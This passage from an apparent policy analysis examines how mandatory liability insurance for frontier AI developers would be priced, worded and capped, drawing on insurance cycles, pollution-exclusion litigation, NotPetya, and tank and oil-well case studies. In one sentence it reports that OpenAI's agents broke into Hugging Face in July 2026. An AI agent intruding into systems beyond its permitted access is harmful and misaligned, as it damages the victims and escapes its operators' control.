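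The model also counts only losses, whereas a sensible insurer would learn from near misses too. And it assumes that developers' losses are independent once the rate is known. If a loss revealed a weakness in a safety method that every developer used, insurers would have good reason to raise prices by more than the table shows.

### What happens when insurers run short of capital

Prices can also jump without any new information about AI. Insurance markets alternate between soft periods, when prices are low and cover is plentiful, and hard periods, when premiums rise quickly and cover is scarce. Winter (1991) observed in *The Liability Insurance Market* that these swings seemed to be growing and had become increasingly concentrated in liability insurance since the 1960s.

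The cycle is puzzling because high prices should attract new capital at once. Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, contrasts two explanations. One is that the cycle is mostly an illusion created by slow regulation and accounting. The other is that a large loss uses up capital that insurers cannot quickly replace, so they sell less cover at higher prices until profits rebuild it.

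The evidence favours a real shortage of capital, at least in hard markets. Gron (1994), in *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, used data from 1949 to 1990 and found support for the prediction that insurers' margins rise when capital is scarce. Choi, Hardigree and Thistle (2002), in *The Property/Liability Insurance Cycle*, compared six pricing models with data from 1935 to 1997 and found that only the capital-shortage model and an actuarial model fitted. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that insurers sell some shares and bonds after losses, but raise little compared with what they have lost. They rely mainly on later profits, which take time to build up. A shortage of capital explains much less of why prices fall so far in soft markets.

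AI developers could face a shortage of insurance because of losses unrelated to AI. Research cited by Kunreuther and colleagues suggests that when an insurer with many kinds of business cuts back after a severe hurricane, it cuts most where future claims are hardest to estimate. Claims from frontier AI would be among the hardest. Price rises can also be extreme. According to Trout, the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport increased more than 275-fold after the September 2001 attacks.

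### How a mandate changes a shortage

In a voluntary market, some buyers leave when prices rise, which limits the increase. Suppose eight developers each buy a $500 million policy for 5 percent of the limit, or $25 million. The most each would pay varies from 5 to 12 percent, with each developer one point above the last. A loss elsewhere then leaves insurers with enough capital for only six policies. Once the price passes 6 percent, the two developers willing to pay the least drop out, and supply matches demand again. The other six each pay a little over $30 million.

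Under a mandate, the two developers cannot drop out unless they stop the work the law covers, so insurers must find capital for all eight policies. Suppose new investors will provide it only for a premium of 15 percent. If every policy sells at the same rate, each of the eight developers pays $75 million, three times the old price. If insurers cannot find investors at any price, some developers cannot comply.

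Captives would limit this increase, because a rich developer would insure itself if outside insurers charged too much. A statute that barred captives, as Trout recommends, would remove that limit. Legislators could soften the increase by temporarily lowering the minimum required coverage during a shortage, although victims would then have less protection.

A mandate also helps steady the market. Insurers that can count on customers next year have more reason to hire specialists and build risk models, and they can hope to recover a large loss from later premiums. Trout credits this with helping to keep nuclear insurance stable. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, so its member insurers can spread a catastrophic loss over many years of future premiums without fear that a rival will undercut them.

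Price stability in the nuclear example depends on the monopoly as well as the mandate. If several insurers competed for AI developers, one that raised its prices to recover an old loss could lose its customers to a newcomer with no such loss. Stability also seems to have come with limited cover, since the maximum the nuclear insurers offer has hardly grown since 1957 after inflation. A mandate that only required developers to buy insurance in a competitive market would probably make prices less stable in its first two years. The effects that steady prices take time, and most of them require a single pool or mutual.

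### The liability insurance crisis of 1985 and 1986

Insurers let general liability premiums for American businesses fall in the early 1980s, then raised prices sharply in 1985 and 1986, cut cover and turned some customers away. Total premiums rose 71 percent in 1985 alone. Since insurers were also reducing cover, the price of each dollar of cover probably rose by more. Harrington and Danzon show that, in hindsight, premiums in 1983 and 1984 were too low to pay for claims and operating expenses, even after allowing for investment income.

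Falling interest rates explain part of the 71 percent increase. Insurers invest premiums until they pay claims, which for product liability took five years or more on average. For example, an insurer that earns 10 percent a year needs $62 now to pay a $100 claim in five years. At 7 percent it needs $71, a substantial rise of 15 percent but far less than the full increase.

Others blame the law for the jump in premiums. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* argues that liability costs had been growing for years and that the jump was only a new sign of that growth. The insurance industry made a similar case at the time, pointing out that payments for general liability and medical malpractice had grown by 22 percent a year while the economy grew by 9 percent. Steady growth in costs explains why premiums had to rise, but not why they fell first and then rose so suddenly.

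Insurers' mistakes and shortage of capital help explain the timing. Insurers had underestimated claims on policies they had already sold. When they corrected those estimates, they lost capital and learned at the same time that new policies would cost them more. Harrington and Danzon found large industry-wide forecasting errors and signs that some insurers had deliberately underpriced policies. Rising legal costs, falling interest rates and scarce capital could all have contributed, and the data do not cleanly separate their effects.

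AI insurance could repeat this sequence, because nobody yet knows how much liability courts will place on developers. Suppose insurers sell cheap policies for two years, and in the third an appeals court rules that developers must pay for damage done by their customers' AI agents. Insurers might then owe more on the old policies and need to raise premiums sharply on new ones, even if the models had become safer.

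### The rise and fall of cyber prices

Cyber insurance went through a similar cycle more recently. Prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware attacks became more frequent and severe, according to S&P Global (2025). The broker Marsh recorded a 96 percent increase in American cyber prices in the third quarter of 2021, the largest since 2015 (Insurance Insider US, *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3*). The increases slowed in 2022, and global prices were falling by the third quarter of 2023.

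Single disasters had much less effect on premiums. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet Trout reports that American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32 percent of their premiums that year, below the usual healthy range of 40 to 60 percent. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion and did not raise premiums much. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021 because criminals were attacking many more policyholders. Trout attributes this largely to the pandemic, which moved office workers onto poorly protected home networks.

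The pattern suggests that a famous AI incident might not raise prices much, but a general increase in claims would. However, premiums from many other customers helped cyber insurers absorb the losses from NotPetya, and insurers covering only eight frontier developers would not have that help.

Cyber insurance prices went from their steepest rise to their first falls in about two years. If AI insurance prices moved at the same speed, a whole cycle could fit into the medium run after a mandate. The fall could be slower, though. Insurers that returned to the cyber market benefited from high prices, but some insurers might stay out of frontier AI at any price.

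By the end of 2025, cyber insurance prices were still falling by 7 percent worldwide and 3 percent in the United States, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026). In Britain, price cuts in 2026 averaged 7 percent and reached 19 percent for companies with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change insurers' terms?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Cyber insurance rates still fell 4 percent worldwide that quarter, their thirteenth consecutive fall, and stayed flat in the United States, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. Marsh reported no general price increase, though it noted closer scrutiny of cyber risks linked to AI, ransomware, privacy and dependence on suppliers.

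The pause in the United States is weak evidence of a reaction to the break-in. American prices had already been falling more slowly than prices elsewhere, and *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that rising claims relative to premiums were bringing the market close to its floor. Insurers had also begun excluding AI from other policies months before July, so an exclusion added since then may be unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in.

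Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026). On December 8, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) still described American prices as level and European prices as under pressure. S&P Global Ratings thought that American rates might rise in the second half of 2027 and that the questions AI raises about cover were unresolved.

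Insurers may not have had time to respond. A business that renewed an annual policy in June 2026 will not face a new price until June 2027. Marsh's fourth-quarter figures, likely to appear early in 2027, will be the first to cover renewals made during most of the autumn attacks, but they will only show what ordinary businesses pay for cyber cover. No published index tracks frontier developers' premiums, so their insurers could have changed terms after July without outsiders knowing.

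## How do policy wording, exclusions and coverage caps change the results?

A premium is hard to interpret without the policy's wording. Two developers could each hold a $500 million policy that satisfies the same statute, but if the wording differs, one might collect the full amount and the other nothing after identical accidents.

### The clauses that decide what a mandate buys

Every liability policy defines the event that obliges the insurer to pay. Policies for company directors usually cover a "wrongful act". The Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021) notes that they pay whether or not a cyber event was involved. A policy that covers "AI model failure" is narrower, because someone has to show what part the model played. Leung and colleagues point out that the AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool that someone used, the product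 that failed, or part of the background. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack on a water plant, and the model worked exactly as its designers intended, the insurer could argue that nothing failed. A statute that defined the covered event by its result, such as deaths for which the developer is liable, would weaken that argument.

Exclusions remove some losses from coverage. If a statute specifies only an amount of coverage, a policy with today's AI exclusions might satisfy it. Even ordinary wording could limit coverage, since liability policies commonly cover only harm that the policyholder neither expected nor intended. Frontier developers publish safety tests that describe how their models could help an attacker. An insurer might cite those tests as proof that the developer expected the harm, which would give developers a reason to publish less.

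The clause that determines which year's policy applies matters because AI harm may take years to reach a court. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victims sue later, while a claims-made policy covers claims made during the year, even if the harm happened earlier. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in 2028 and use them in an attack in 2029, and the victims sue in 2031. The developer would need a 2029 policy if its cover was occurrence-based, or a 2031 policy if it was claims-made. If the developer had closed in 2030, it would have no 2031 policy, so a mandate that accepts claims-made cover should also require developers that leave the market to buy cover for late claims.

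Claims-made cover could make a mandate look cheaper in its first years than it really is. Few victims sue in the year of an accident, so a first policy that excludes earlier harm has few claims to cover, and its price tends to rise at each renewal even if the risk stays the same. Occurrence cover avoids this, but it depends on the insurer still being in business when claims arrive. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Morton Intern. v. General Acc. Ins* (1993) concerned mercury pollution and policies dating back to the early 1960s. One of the main insurers had already gone into liquidation, and for some policy years the parties had to work from sample forms because nobody produced the originals.

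The definition of a single occurrence can matter as much as the limit. Suppose a faulty agent costs 400 customers $1 million each, and the developer's policy has a $100 million limit and a $5 million deductible per occurrence. If the faulty release counts as one occurrence, the insurer pays $100 million of the $400 million. If each customer's loss counts separately, every loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. With a $100,000 deductible, separate counting would cost the insurer $360 million, unless the policy had a lower aggregate limit, a ceiling on all payments in a year. The developer and the insurer therefore can't be sure before a loss which definition will favor them.

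Legal costs can also use up the limit, because some policies pay for the policyholder's lawyers out of it rather than on top of it. If $30 million of legal fees come out of a $100 million limit, $70 million remains for victims. These costs can be large. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994) reports an estimate by the research organisation RAND that, from 1986 to 1989, 88 percent of insurers' spending on Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, went on transaction costs, such as disputes over who was liable, rather than cleanup. The figure comes from the early years of a programme with unusually complicated liability, and it includes disputes between insurers and their own customers, which would not reduce a policy's limit. Still, lawsuits over a frontier model could also be complicated, with unsettled law and several companies to blame. A statute can protect victims'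 compensation from legal costs by requiring the full minimum coverage to remain available for damages.

### Decades of argument over "sudden and accidental"

In 1966, American insurers broadened their standard liability policy from damage "caused by accident" to include damage from gradual exposure, provided the policyholder neither expected nor intended it. Courts generally read this as covering gradual pollution. After several environmental disasters in the 1960s, insurers drafted a clause that excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental", and used it widely from 1973 to 1985.

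When companies began to receive large cleanup bills in the early 1980s, who paid depended on the meaning of "sudden". A slow leak that nobody had noticed was covered if the word meant "unexpected", but not if it meant "abrupt". Florida's Supreme Court split four to three on the meaning, according to the Law Gazette. New Mexico's highest court chose "unexpected" after consulting dictionaries and the drafting history, according to RT Specialty's *Pollution exclusion*. Most courts eventually took the word to refer to time, according to IRMI's *sudden and accidental*.

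In *Morton*, the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that "sudden" referred to time but refused to enforce the clause as written. Insurers had told state regulators that the clause merely clarified existing cover, and had not suggested lowering premiums, even though the clause read literally removed most cover for pollution. The court therefore let them exclude only the intentional release of known pollutants. It also held that cleanup costs counted as "damages", as most courts had, although some federal appeals courts disagreed. An AI developer could face the same question about its own costs if a regulator ordered it to withdraw a model or repair its customers' systems.

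Insurers broadened their pollution exclusions in 1985, yet courts are still interpreting them. Shaw Local's *State permit doesn't automatically entitle Sterigenics to pollution coverage, court finds* (2026) recounts that an earlier Illinois decision had confined the exclusions to "traditional environmental pollution". Two companies argued that emissions under a state permit fell outside that category. In January 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a permit "has no relevance" to whether the exclusion applies, according to Honigman's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Pollution Exclusion Applies Regardless of Government Permit* (2026). By analogy, an AI exclusion could still remove cover from a developer whose model had passed a government safety test.

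Unclear wording raises the ambiguity loading, because the insurer has to estimate the chance that a court will make it pay as well as the chance of an accident. Suppose a developer has a 3 percent annual chance of a $500 million loss, and an exclusion that would bar the claim has an even chance of holding up in court. The expected claim is $7.5 million a year, but a cautious insurer may charge as if the exclusion will fail, which means $15 million before any loading. The developer may think the cover is worth less than $7.5 million, since it might have to sue to be paid. They might not reach a deal in a voluntary market, but under a mandate the developer has to buy the cover anyway.

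Standard wording adds a correlated risk, because one ruling on a clause changes what insurers owe on every policy that contains it. Regulators could review the wording before insurers sell the policies, but *Morton* suggests that regulators need enough expertise to test what insurers tell them.

### When clear wording removes cover

The drug company Merck lost the use of much of its network on June 27, 2017, when the NotPetya malware arrived through Ukrainian accounting software and infected more than 40,000 of its machines. Merck had property policies that expressly covered corrupted data, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most of the insurers believed Russia was responsible and refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

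In the dispute over Merck's NotPetya losses, the insurers argued that "hostile" in the war exclusion included any act of ill will by a state. The New Jersey Appellate Division held in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) that the exclusion required military action, because courts must read exclusions narrowly. The trial court had pointed out that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the wording. By the time of the appellate ruling, eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million. They settled in January 2024, just before argument in the state's Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential.

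The same argument could arise if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model and used it in an attack. Merck was claiming for its own losses and could wait six and a half years. People injured through an AI developer's negligence might have to wait while the developer and its insurer argued about the policy. A statute could spare them that wait by letting them claim directly from the insurer, as the Oil Pollution Act did for oil spills.

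Lloyd's, the London insurance market, tried to prevent such disputes by ending silent cyber cover, in which a policy doesn't say whether it covers cyber losses. In a July 2019 bulletin, it told its insurers to either include or exclude these losses explicitly in every policy (Lloyd's, 2019). The rule applied to property policies from January 2020, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability policies and reinsurance in 2020 and 2021.

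Clearer policy wording has tended to reduce cover for attacks by governments. Lloyd's' *State backed cyber attack wordings* explains that such attacks may be designed to cause failures across a whole country, so Lloyd's wants insurers to cover them only in a controlled way. It later stopped approving wordings that extend cover for cyber war, according to Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's provides tighter guidance on cyber war wordings*. A company in Merck's position would now be less likely to have a dispute, but probably also less likely to be paid. Lloyd's has also warned that it is still not always clear whether underwriters mean their cyber policies to cover liability, according to Reinsurance News' *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*.

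Leung and colleagues argue that AI exclusions reduce ambiguity "by removing coverage rather than clarifying it". If a statute required only clear wording, insurers could easily comply by excluding AI harms. To secure coverage as well, legislators would have to list the harms that every policy must cover. That would increase the losses insurers expect to pay, but reduce the extra they charge for uncertainty about how courts will rule.

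### Minimums, policy limits and liability caps

A statutory minimum sets how much cover a developer must buy, and a liability cap sets the most it can owe, insured or not. The policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, can differ from both. Suppose the minimum is $500 million, the developer chooses an $800 million policy, and the law caps its liability at $1 billion. If an accident causes $3 billion of harm, the insurer pays $800 million, the developer pays $200 million, and the victims bear $2 billion unless the government helps them. Without the liability cap, the developer would owe another $2 billion, and the victims would collect as much of it as the developer could pay.

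| Change | Supply of cover | Price | Victims | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher statutory minimum | May exceed what insurers will sell | Rises, sharply if capital is scarce | Can count on more money | Insurers have more reason to inspect |
| Higher policy limit | Ties up more capital per developer | Total premium rises | Depend less on the developer's assets | Depends on the developer's wealth and the insurer's checks |
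| Lower liability cap | Easier to provide if the cap is below the policy limit | Falls if the cap is below the policy limit | Lose whatever exceeds the cap | Less reason to prevent harm above the cap |

Trout treats the policy limit as the main influence on how much moral hazard insurance creates. A higher limit could therefore reduce care most at a rich developer, which would otherwise pay for the loss itself. A judgment-proof developer has less of its own money at stake even without insurance.

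Trout also expects a liability cap to reduce premiums, but it would do so only if it limited what the insurer might pay. A $10 billion liability cap would barely lower the price of a $2 billion policy, because the insurer could never pay more than $2 billion in damages. Trout thinks a high cap would do little harm to safety, because beyond some level of damage, extra liability probably doesn't make developers more careful. This is plausible for general precautions such as testing and staff training, but less so for measures that matter only in extreme cases, such as protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service.

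### Why capital needs rise faster than expected losses

This example uses invented numbers and ignores smaller claims and deductibles. Each year a developer has a 10 percent chance of a claim above $10 million. The chance that such a claim exceeds x million dollars is 10/x, so one in ten exceeds $100 million and one in a hundred exceeds $1 billion.

The insurer pays the first $10 million of every such claim, and each further million only if the claim is large enough to reach it. With a limit of L million dollars, its expected yearly cost in millions is therefore

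0.1 × (10 + ∫ 10/x dx, from 10 to L) = 1 + ln(L/10)

| Policy limit | Expected yearly cost | Yearly chance of paying the full limit | Yearly return to investors if they set aside the full limit, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3.3 million | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| $500 million | $4.9 million | 1 in 500 | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $6.3 million | 1 in 2,000 | $200 million |

Raising the limit twentyfold less than doubles the expected cost, because claims become rarer in proportion to their size. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds the same $2.3 million, so the expected cost would be infinite without a limit. Real harm is finite, however. If it could not exceed the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, the expected cost would be about $15 million a year, but no insurer could pay the largest claims.

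Raising a policy's limit increases the capital an insurer needs much faster than it increases expected claims, because the insurer must be able to pay a claim as large as the limit. Going from $500 million to $2 billion adds $1.4 million to expected yearly claims but requires another $1.5 billion in capital. If that capital backed only this developer and investors wanted a 10 percent annual return, they would need $150 million a year. If each dollar backed ten unrelated risks, the extra coverage would cost $15 million a year, still more than ten times its expected claims.

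A weak solvency rule would make a large policy look affordable. If regulators required an insurer of this one developer to have only a 99 percent chance of staying solvent each year, it could back any of the three policies with $100 million, because the yearly chance of a larger claim is 1 percent. The insurer would then be unable to pay claims on the $2 billion policy in full after most of the accidents that justified so large a minimum.

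Higher limits also make the price more sensitive to guesses about the largest claims. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is (10/x)^0.8, so 2.5 percent of claims exceed $1 billion instead of 1 percent. The expected cost of the $100 million policy rises by about a fifth, to $3.9 million, but that of the $2 billion policy rises by about two-thirds, to $10.4 million. There have been too few AI claims so far for any insurer to tell which curve is right. The premiums that insurers suggested to Trout, 6 to 10 percent of the limit, would be four to seven times the expected cost of a $300 million policy in the first version of the example, but this uncertainty is one reason they may not be excessive.

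### Trout's two designs

Trout strongly prefers a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate to a broad, shallow and permissive one. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
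| Minimum | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic harm from AI agents |
| Accepted insurers | Any, including captives | Highly rated insurers, no pure captives |
| Predicted pool | Large, but without the biggest developers | Small, with all the leading developers |
| Predicted price | Pulled up by uncertainty and down by competition | Very high, with too few sellers above about $500 million |
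| Predicted selection | The largest firms leave for captives | No exit to captives, and probably a single insurer |

Under the broad design, Trout expects enough insurers to offer coverage. Several that specialise in unusual risks would compete, and many others would exclude AI from their ordinary policies and sell AI coverage as an add-on. Businesses would know better what they were covered for. But insurers would spread their attention over many customers and exclude catastrophes from the policies. Forbidding that exclusion would help a little, but one insurance insider told Trout that even then an insurer might at best form a working group on catastrophic AI risk, and at worst assign the work to someone who is already busy.

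The narrow design would change much more, because no developer's existing cover comes close to meeting it. It would also fail without a new source of cover. Trout proposes a mutual owned by the developers or, failing that, a pool that the government forces insurers to join. Either would probably have a monopoly. Trout admits that halting AI development because nobody would sell the insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". Premiums would be high, but Trout thinks the leading developers could afford them. If the law also covers smaller developers, Trout suggests scaling the minimum to each developer's level of activity.

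Trout's commercial interest calls for some caution, although the narrow design would send the business to a mutual or a pool and not obviously to Trout's employer. A bigger weakness is that the two designs differ in almost every respect, so the comparison can't show which differences matter. Legislators could also combine the designs, for example in a mandate that covers only frontier developers, forbids exclusions for catastrophes, bars captives, and sets minimum coverage at $300 million, roughly what insurers told Trout they might sell.

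In the severity example, a $300 million policy has an expected cost of $4.4 million a year, about 70 percent of the cost of a $2 billion policy. At the suggested rates, eight developers would pay a total of $144 million to $240 million a year, enough to employ many specialists. A single $300 million claim could use up one to two years of premiums from the whole pool, which seems a strong enough incentive for an insurer to take catastrophes seriously, though Trout might reply that only a multibillion-dollar stake would be enough. The main drawback is that victims of the largest accidents would have $1.7 billion less insurance to draw on.

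### Raising the minimum in steps

Britain has raised its cap on nuclear liability in steps, and legislators could raise the minimum coverage for AI developers in the same way. An operator's liability for an accident was capped at £140 million. Hogan Lovells' *Changes to liability for nuclear installations* (2021) describes an increase to €700 million at the start of 2022, followed by yearly steps of €100 million up to €1.2 billion, which would put the last step in January 2027. Public funds provide another €300 million, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Nuclear Liability in UK 2004 Protocols* (2016). The cap also varies with the hazard. For transport, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2023) lists liability from €80 million to €1.2 billion for most operators, depending on the substance.

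Insurers kept up with the increase. Before the first step, the nuclear insurers' pool said it could cover the whole rise and the new kinds of damage added by the law, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation*. This is good evidence that a published timetable can increase insurance capacity, but the pool had worked with operators and government since the 1950s. The liability cap also rose with the insurance, so insurers always knew the most that an operator could owe. The higher amounts came from a 2004 international agreement, so the first step took almost eighteen years to arrive. A timetable for AI could slip in the same way if developers or insurers lobbied for delay.

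A phase-in would give AI insurers time to hire specialists, test models and raise capital, but they would still be guessing about very large claims when the full requirement took effect. Suppose the minimum cover starts at $100 million and reaches $2 billion after five years. In the severity example, eight developers with independent claims would together have about a one in three chance of producing at least one claim above $100 million in those five years, and about an 8 percent chance of producing one above $500 million. Models would also become more capable during the phase-in, and a serious accident might happen while cover was still low.

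Phasing in the required amount of coverage seems better than demanding $2 billion at once from a market that cannot supply it. But it would be a mistake to phase in the covered harms, because insurers that could exclude catastrophes during the first years would have no reason to study them, and the later steps would be no easier to insure.

The date clause would also determine how soon the higher minimum helped injured people. Someone injured in the first year who sued in the sixth would have a $100 million policy to claim against under occurrence cover. Under claims-made cover, they might be able to claim against the $2 billion policy, provided it covered injuries dating back to the first year and the developer was still in business to buy it.

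## Would developers give up activities that insurers refuse to cover?

De-risking means stopping or changing an activity because insurers refuse to cover it, restrict the cover or charge too much for it. CSIS writes that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is "effectively prohibited". Frontier developers have been an exception so far. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover for their largest risks but still train and sell models. A mandate would change this only if it barred developers from doing this work without cover.

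### From a refusal to a decision

An insurer's reluctance to cover an activity could have almost no effect or amount to a ban, depending on how the statute treats exclusions. Suppose the statute requires each developer to hold a $500 million policy but lets insurers write exclusions. An insurer that doesn't want to cover a planned release of model weights can exclude it. The developer still holds a valid policy, so it can release the weights and pay for any harm itself. If the statute instead requires the policy to cover everything the developer does, the insurer must price the release or refuse the whole policy. A developer that finds no other insurer must then drop the release or break the law.

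Short of refusing to cover an activity, insurers can add a surcharge, lower the coverage limit for it, or set conditions, such as human approval of an agent's payments. Trout notes that they can also refuse to pay a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms.

To use invented numbers, suppose a developer sells an AI agent that earns $60 million a year before insurance. The agent can spend money and run code without asking anyone, so the insurer wants $80 million to cover it.

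| Developer's response | Earnings before insurance | Premium or expected losses | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the agent unchanged | $60 million | $80 million | −$20 million |
| Add human approval and monitoring | $45 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Sell only to vetted customers | $30 million | $8 million | $22 million |
| Use a captive | $60 million | $10 million (developer's estimate) | $50 million |
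| Move the agent to an affiliate with $5 million in assets | $58 million | $5 million at most | $53 million or more |
| Sell only in countries without a mandate | $20 million | $3 million (developer's estimate) | $17 million |
| Stop, or wait for a lower price | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the developer has to use an outside insurer, it adds the safeguards, which is what supporters of a mandate want. If the law lets it use a captive insurer, the developer changes nothing, because it thinks the risk is far smaller than the outside insurer does. Using an affiliate with few assets is even more attractive if the mandate doesn't cover the affiliate. Waiting makes sense only if the developer expects insurers to charge much less after a year or two of experience.

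### Doing less or taking more care

Insurance can reduce harm by making a developer do less of something risky or take more care each time. For a driver, activity is the number of miles driven, and care is how safely they drive each mile. Trout mostly discusses care, because insurers find it harder to observe.

Suppose customers use 10,000 agents, each of which causes an average of $100 of damage a year, and the developer pays for none of it. Total damage is $1 million a year. An insurer then charges $100 per agent, and the developer passes the charge on. Customers give up 20 agents for every dollar added to the price, so use falls to 8,000 agents and damage to $800,000. A safeguard costing $20 per agent would halve the risk, but the developer has no reason to add it if the premium stays at $100.

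If the insurer cut the premium to $50 when it saw the safeguard in place, the developer would add the safeguard, and the cost per agent would rise by only $70. Customers would then use 8,600 agents, and damage would fall to $430,000. With a premium based on the developer's care, customers would use more agents than under the flat charge, and victims would suffer about half as much damage.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

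The best evidence on risk-based premiums comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. They could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per leak or join a state fund. Private cover was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds, financed mainly by a fuel tax. Owners who joined a fund typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

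The funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and its tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leaks in the two states and Indiana from 1990 to 2003. The comparison avoids much of the usual adverse selection problem because every owner preferred the subsidised fund and bought private insurance only when the fund closed.

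Private insurers charged much more for riskier tanks. In 1997, three insurers wanted between $825 and $1,350 a year to cover a new three-tank fibreglass system. For bare steel tanks from 1975 with no corrosion protection, one wanted $3,800, another wanted $5,610, and the third refused to cover them.

| Leaks per 100 stations per year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all stations | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
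| Illinois, all stations | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 |
| Michigan, stations open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 | −4.57 |
| Illinois, stations open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 | −2.55 |

The rates for all stations include stations that had closed. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 stations than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

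Michigan and Illinois lost similar shares of their stations. The share in operation fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, mostly because of changes in the industry and new technical standards. Private insurance added perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a station's costs, too little to close a business that had cost $100,000 or more to set up. But the stations that closed in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks, which accounts for about half of the state's extra improvement over Illinois. The other half came from stations that stayed open, which removed tanks or took better care of them.

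An insurance surcharge on old tanks can make it worthwhile to replace them early. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks one year early cost an owner about $2,700, mostly in interest, but saved about $3,300 in premiums. An owner in a state fund faced the same cost without any savings on premiums.

Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so the 1998 federal deadline for upgrading tanks might have helped it more than Illinois anyway. Yin and colleagues reply that Michigan had expected more leaks than its neighbours. The larger problem with applying the study to AI is that it compares two kinds of compulsory cover, one with risk-based prices and one without. It is good evidence that a mandate works better when prices follow risk, but it doesn't measure what happens when uninsured firms have to insure for the first time.

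Tanks are also much easier to assess than AI models. An insurer could learn most of what it needed from a tank's age and material, and the way tanks rust doesn't change from year to year.

### Small oil producers in Texas

Texas provides better evidence on firms that previously had little or no cover. A 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to obtain a bond, a guarantee that a third party would pay if the producer did not clean up its wells. Insurers based the price on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

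Texas producers had to comply with the rule when they next renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule applied to them. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare producers that already had bonds with those that did not.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that the rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent. Almost all of the increase came from small firms. The share leaving rose from about 17 percent the year before to 28 percent among the smallest fifth of producers, but stayed at 7 percent among the largest fifth. Output at the smaller four-fifths of firms also fell by about 5 percent when they obtained bonds.

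The environmental record improved after the rule. Departing producers had been leaving about 16 orphan wells (wells that nobody has properly sealed) a month, and this fell to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by nearly a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well loses control of its pressure, fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent relative to Louisiana. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular firms.

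Boomhower found that most oil production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, while some high-cost production ended. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, about 16 percent of leases passed to another operator that year, compared with 9 percent in nearby years. For their best leases, the share rose from 4 to 13 percent.

If AI followed this pattern, a small developer that could not insure a product might sell it to Google or Microsoft. The product would survive under an owner with more money to pay claims, but there would be fewer independent developers. The comparison with Texas fits frontier AI only loosely. Four-fifths of the Texas producers earned less than about $1 million a year, so the cost of a bond could determine whether they stayed in business. The same cost would be negligible for Anthropic. Firms near a statute's lower threshold are the most likely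 to behave like small Texas producers, and a narrow mandate would exclude them.

In Texas, exits rose within the year the rule took effect, and lease transfers clustered in the two months before each producer's deadline and in the deadline month itself. In Michigan, the gap in leak rates began to close in 1996, the first full year of private insurance. AI developers could therefore start reducing risk when they buy their first policy, or even before, and not only in the medium run. This would probably take longer wherever insurers must first work out which activities are dangerous.

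### When somebody checks for insurance

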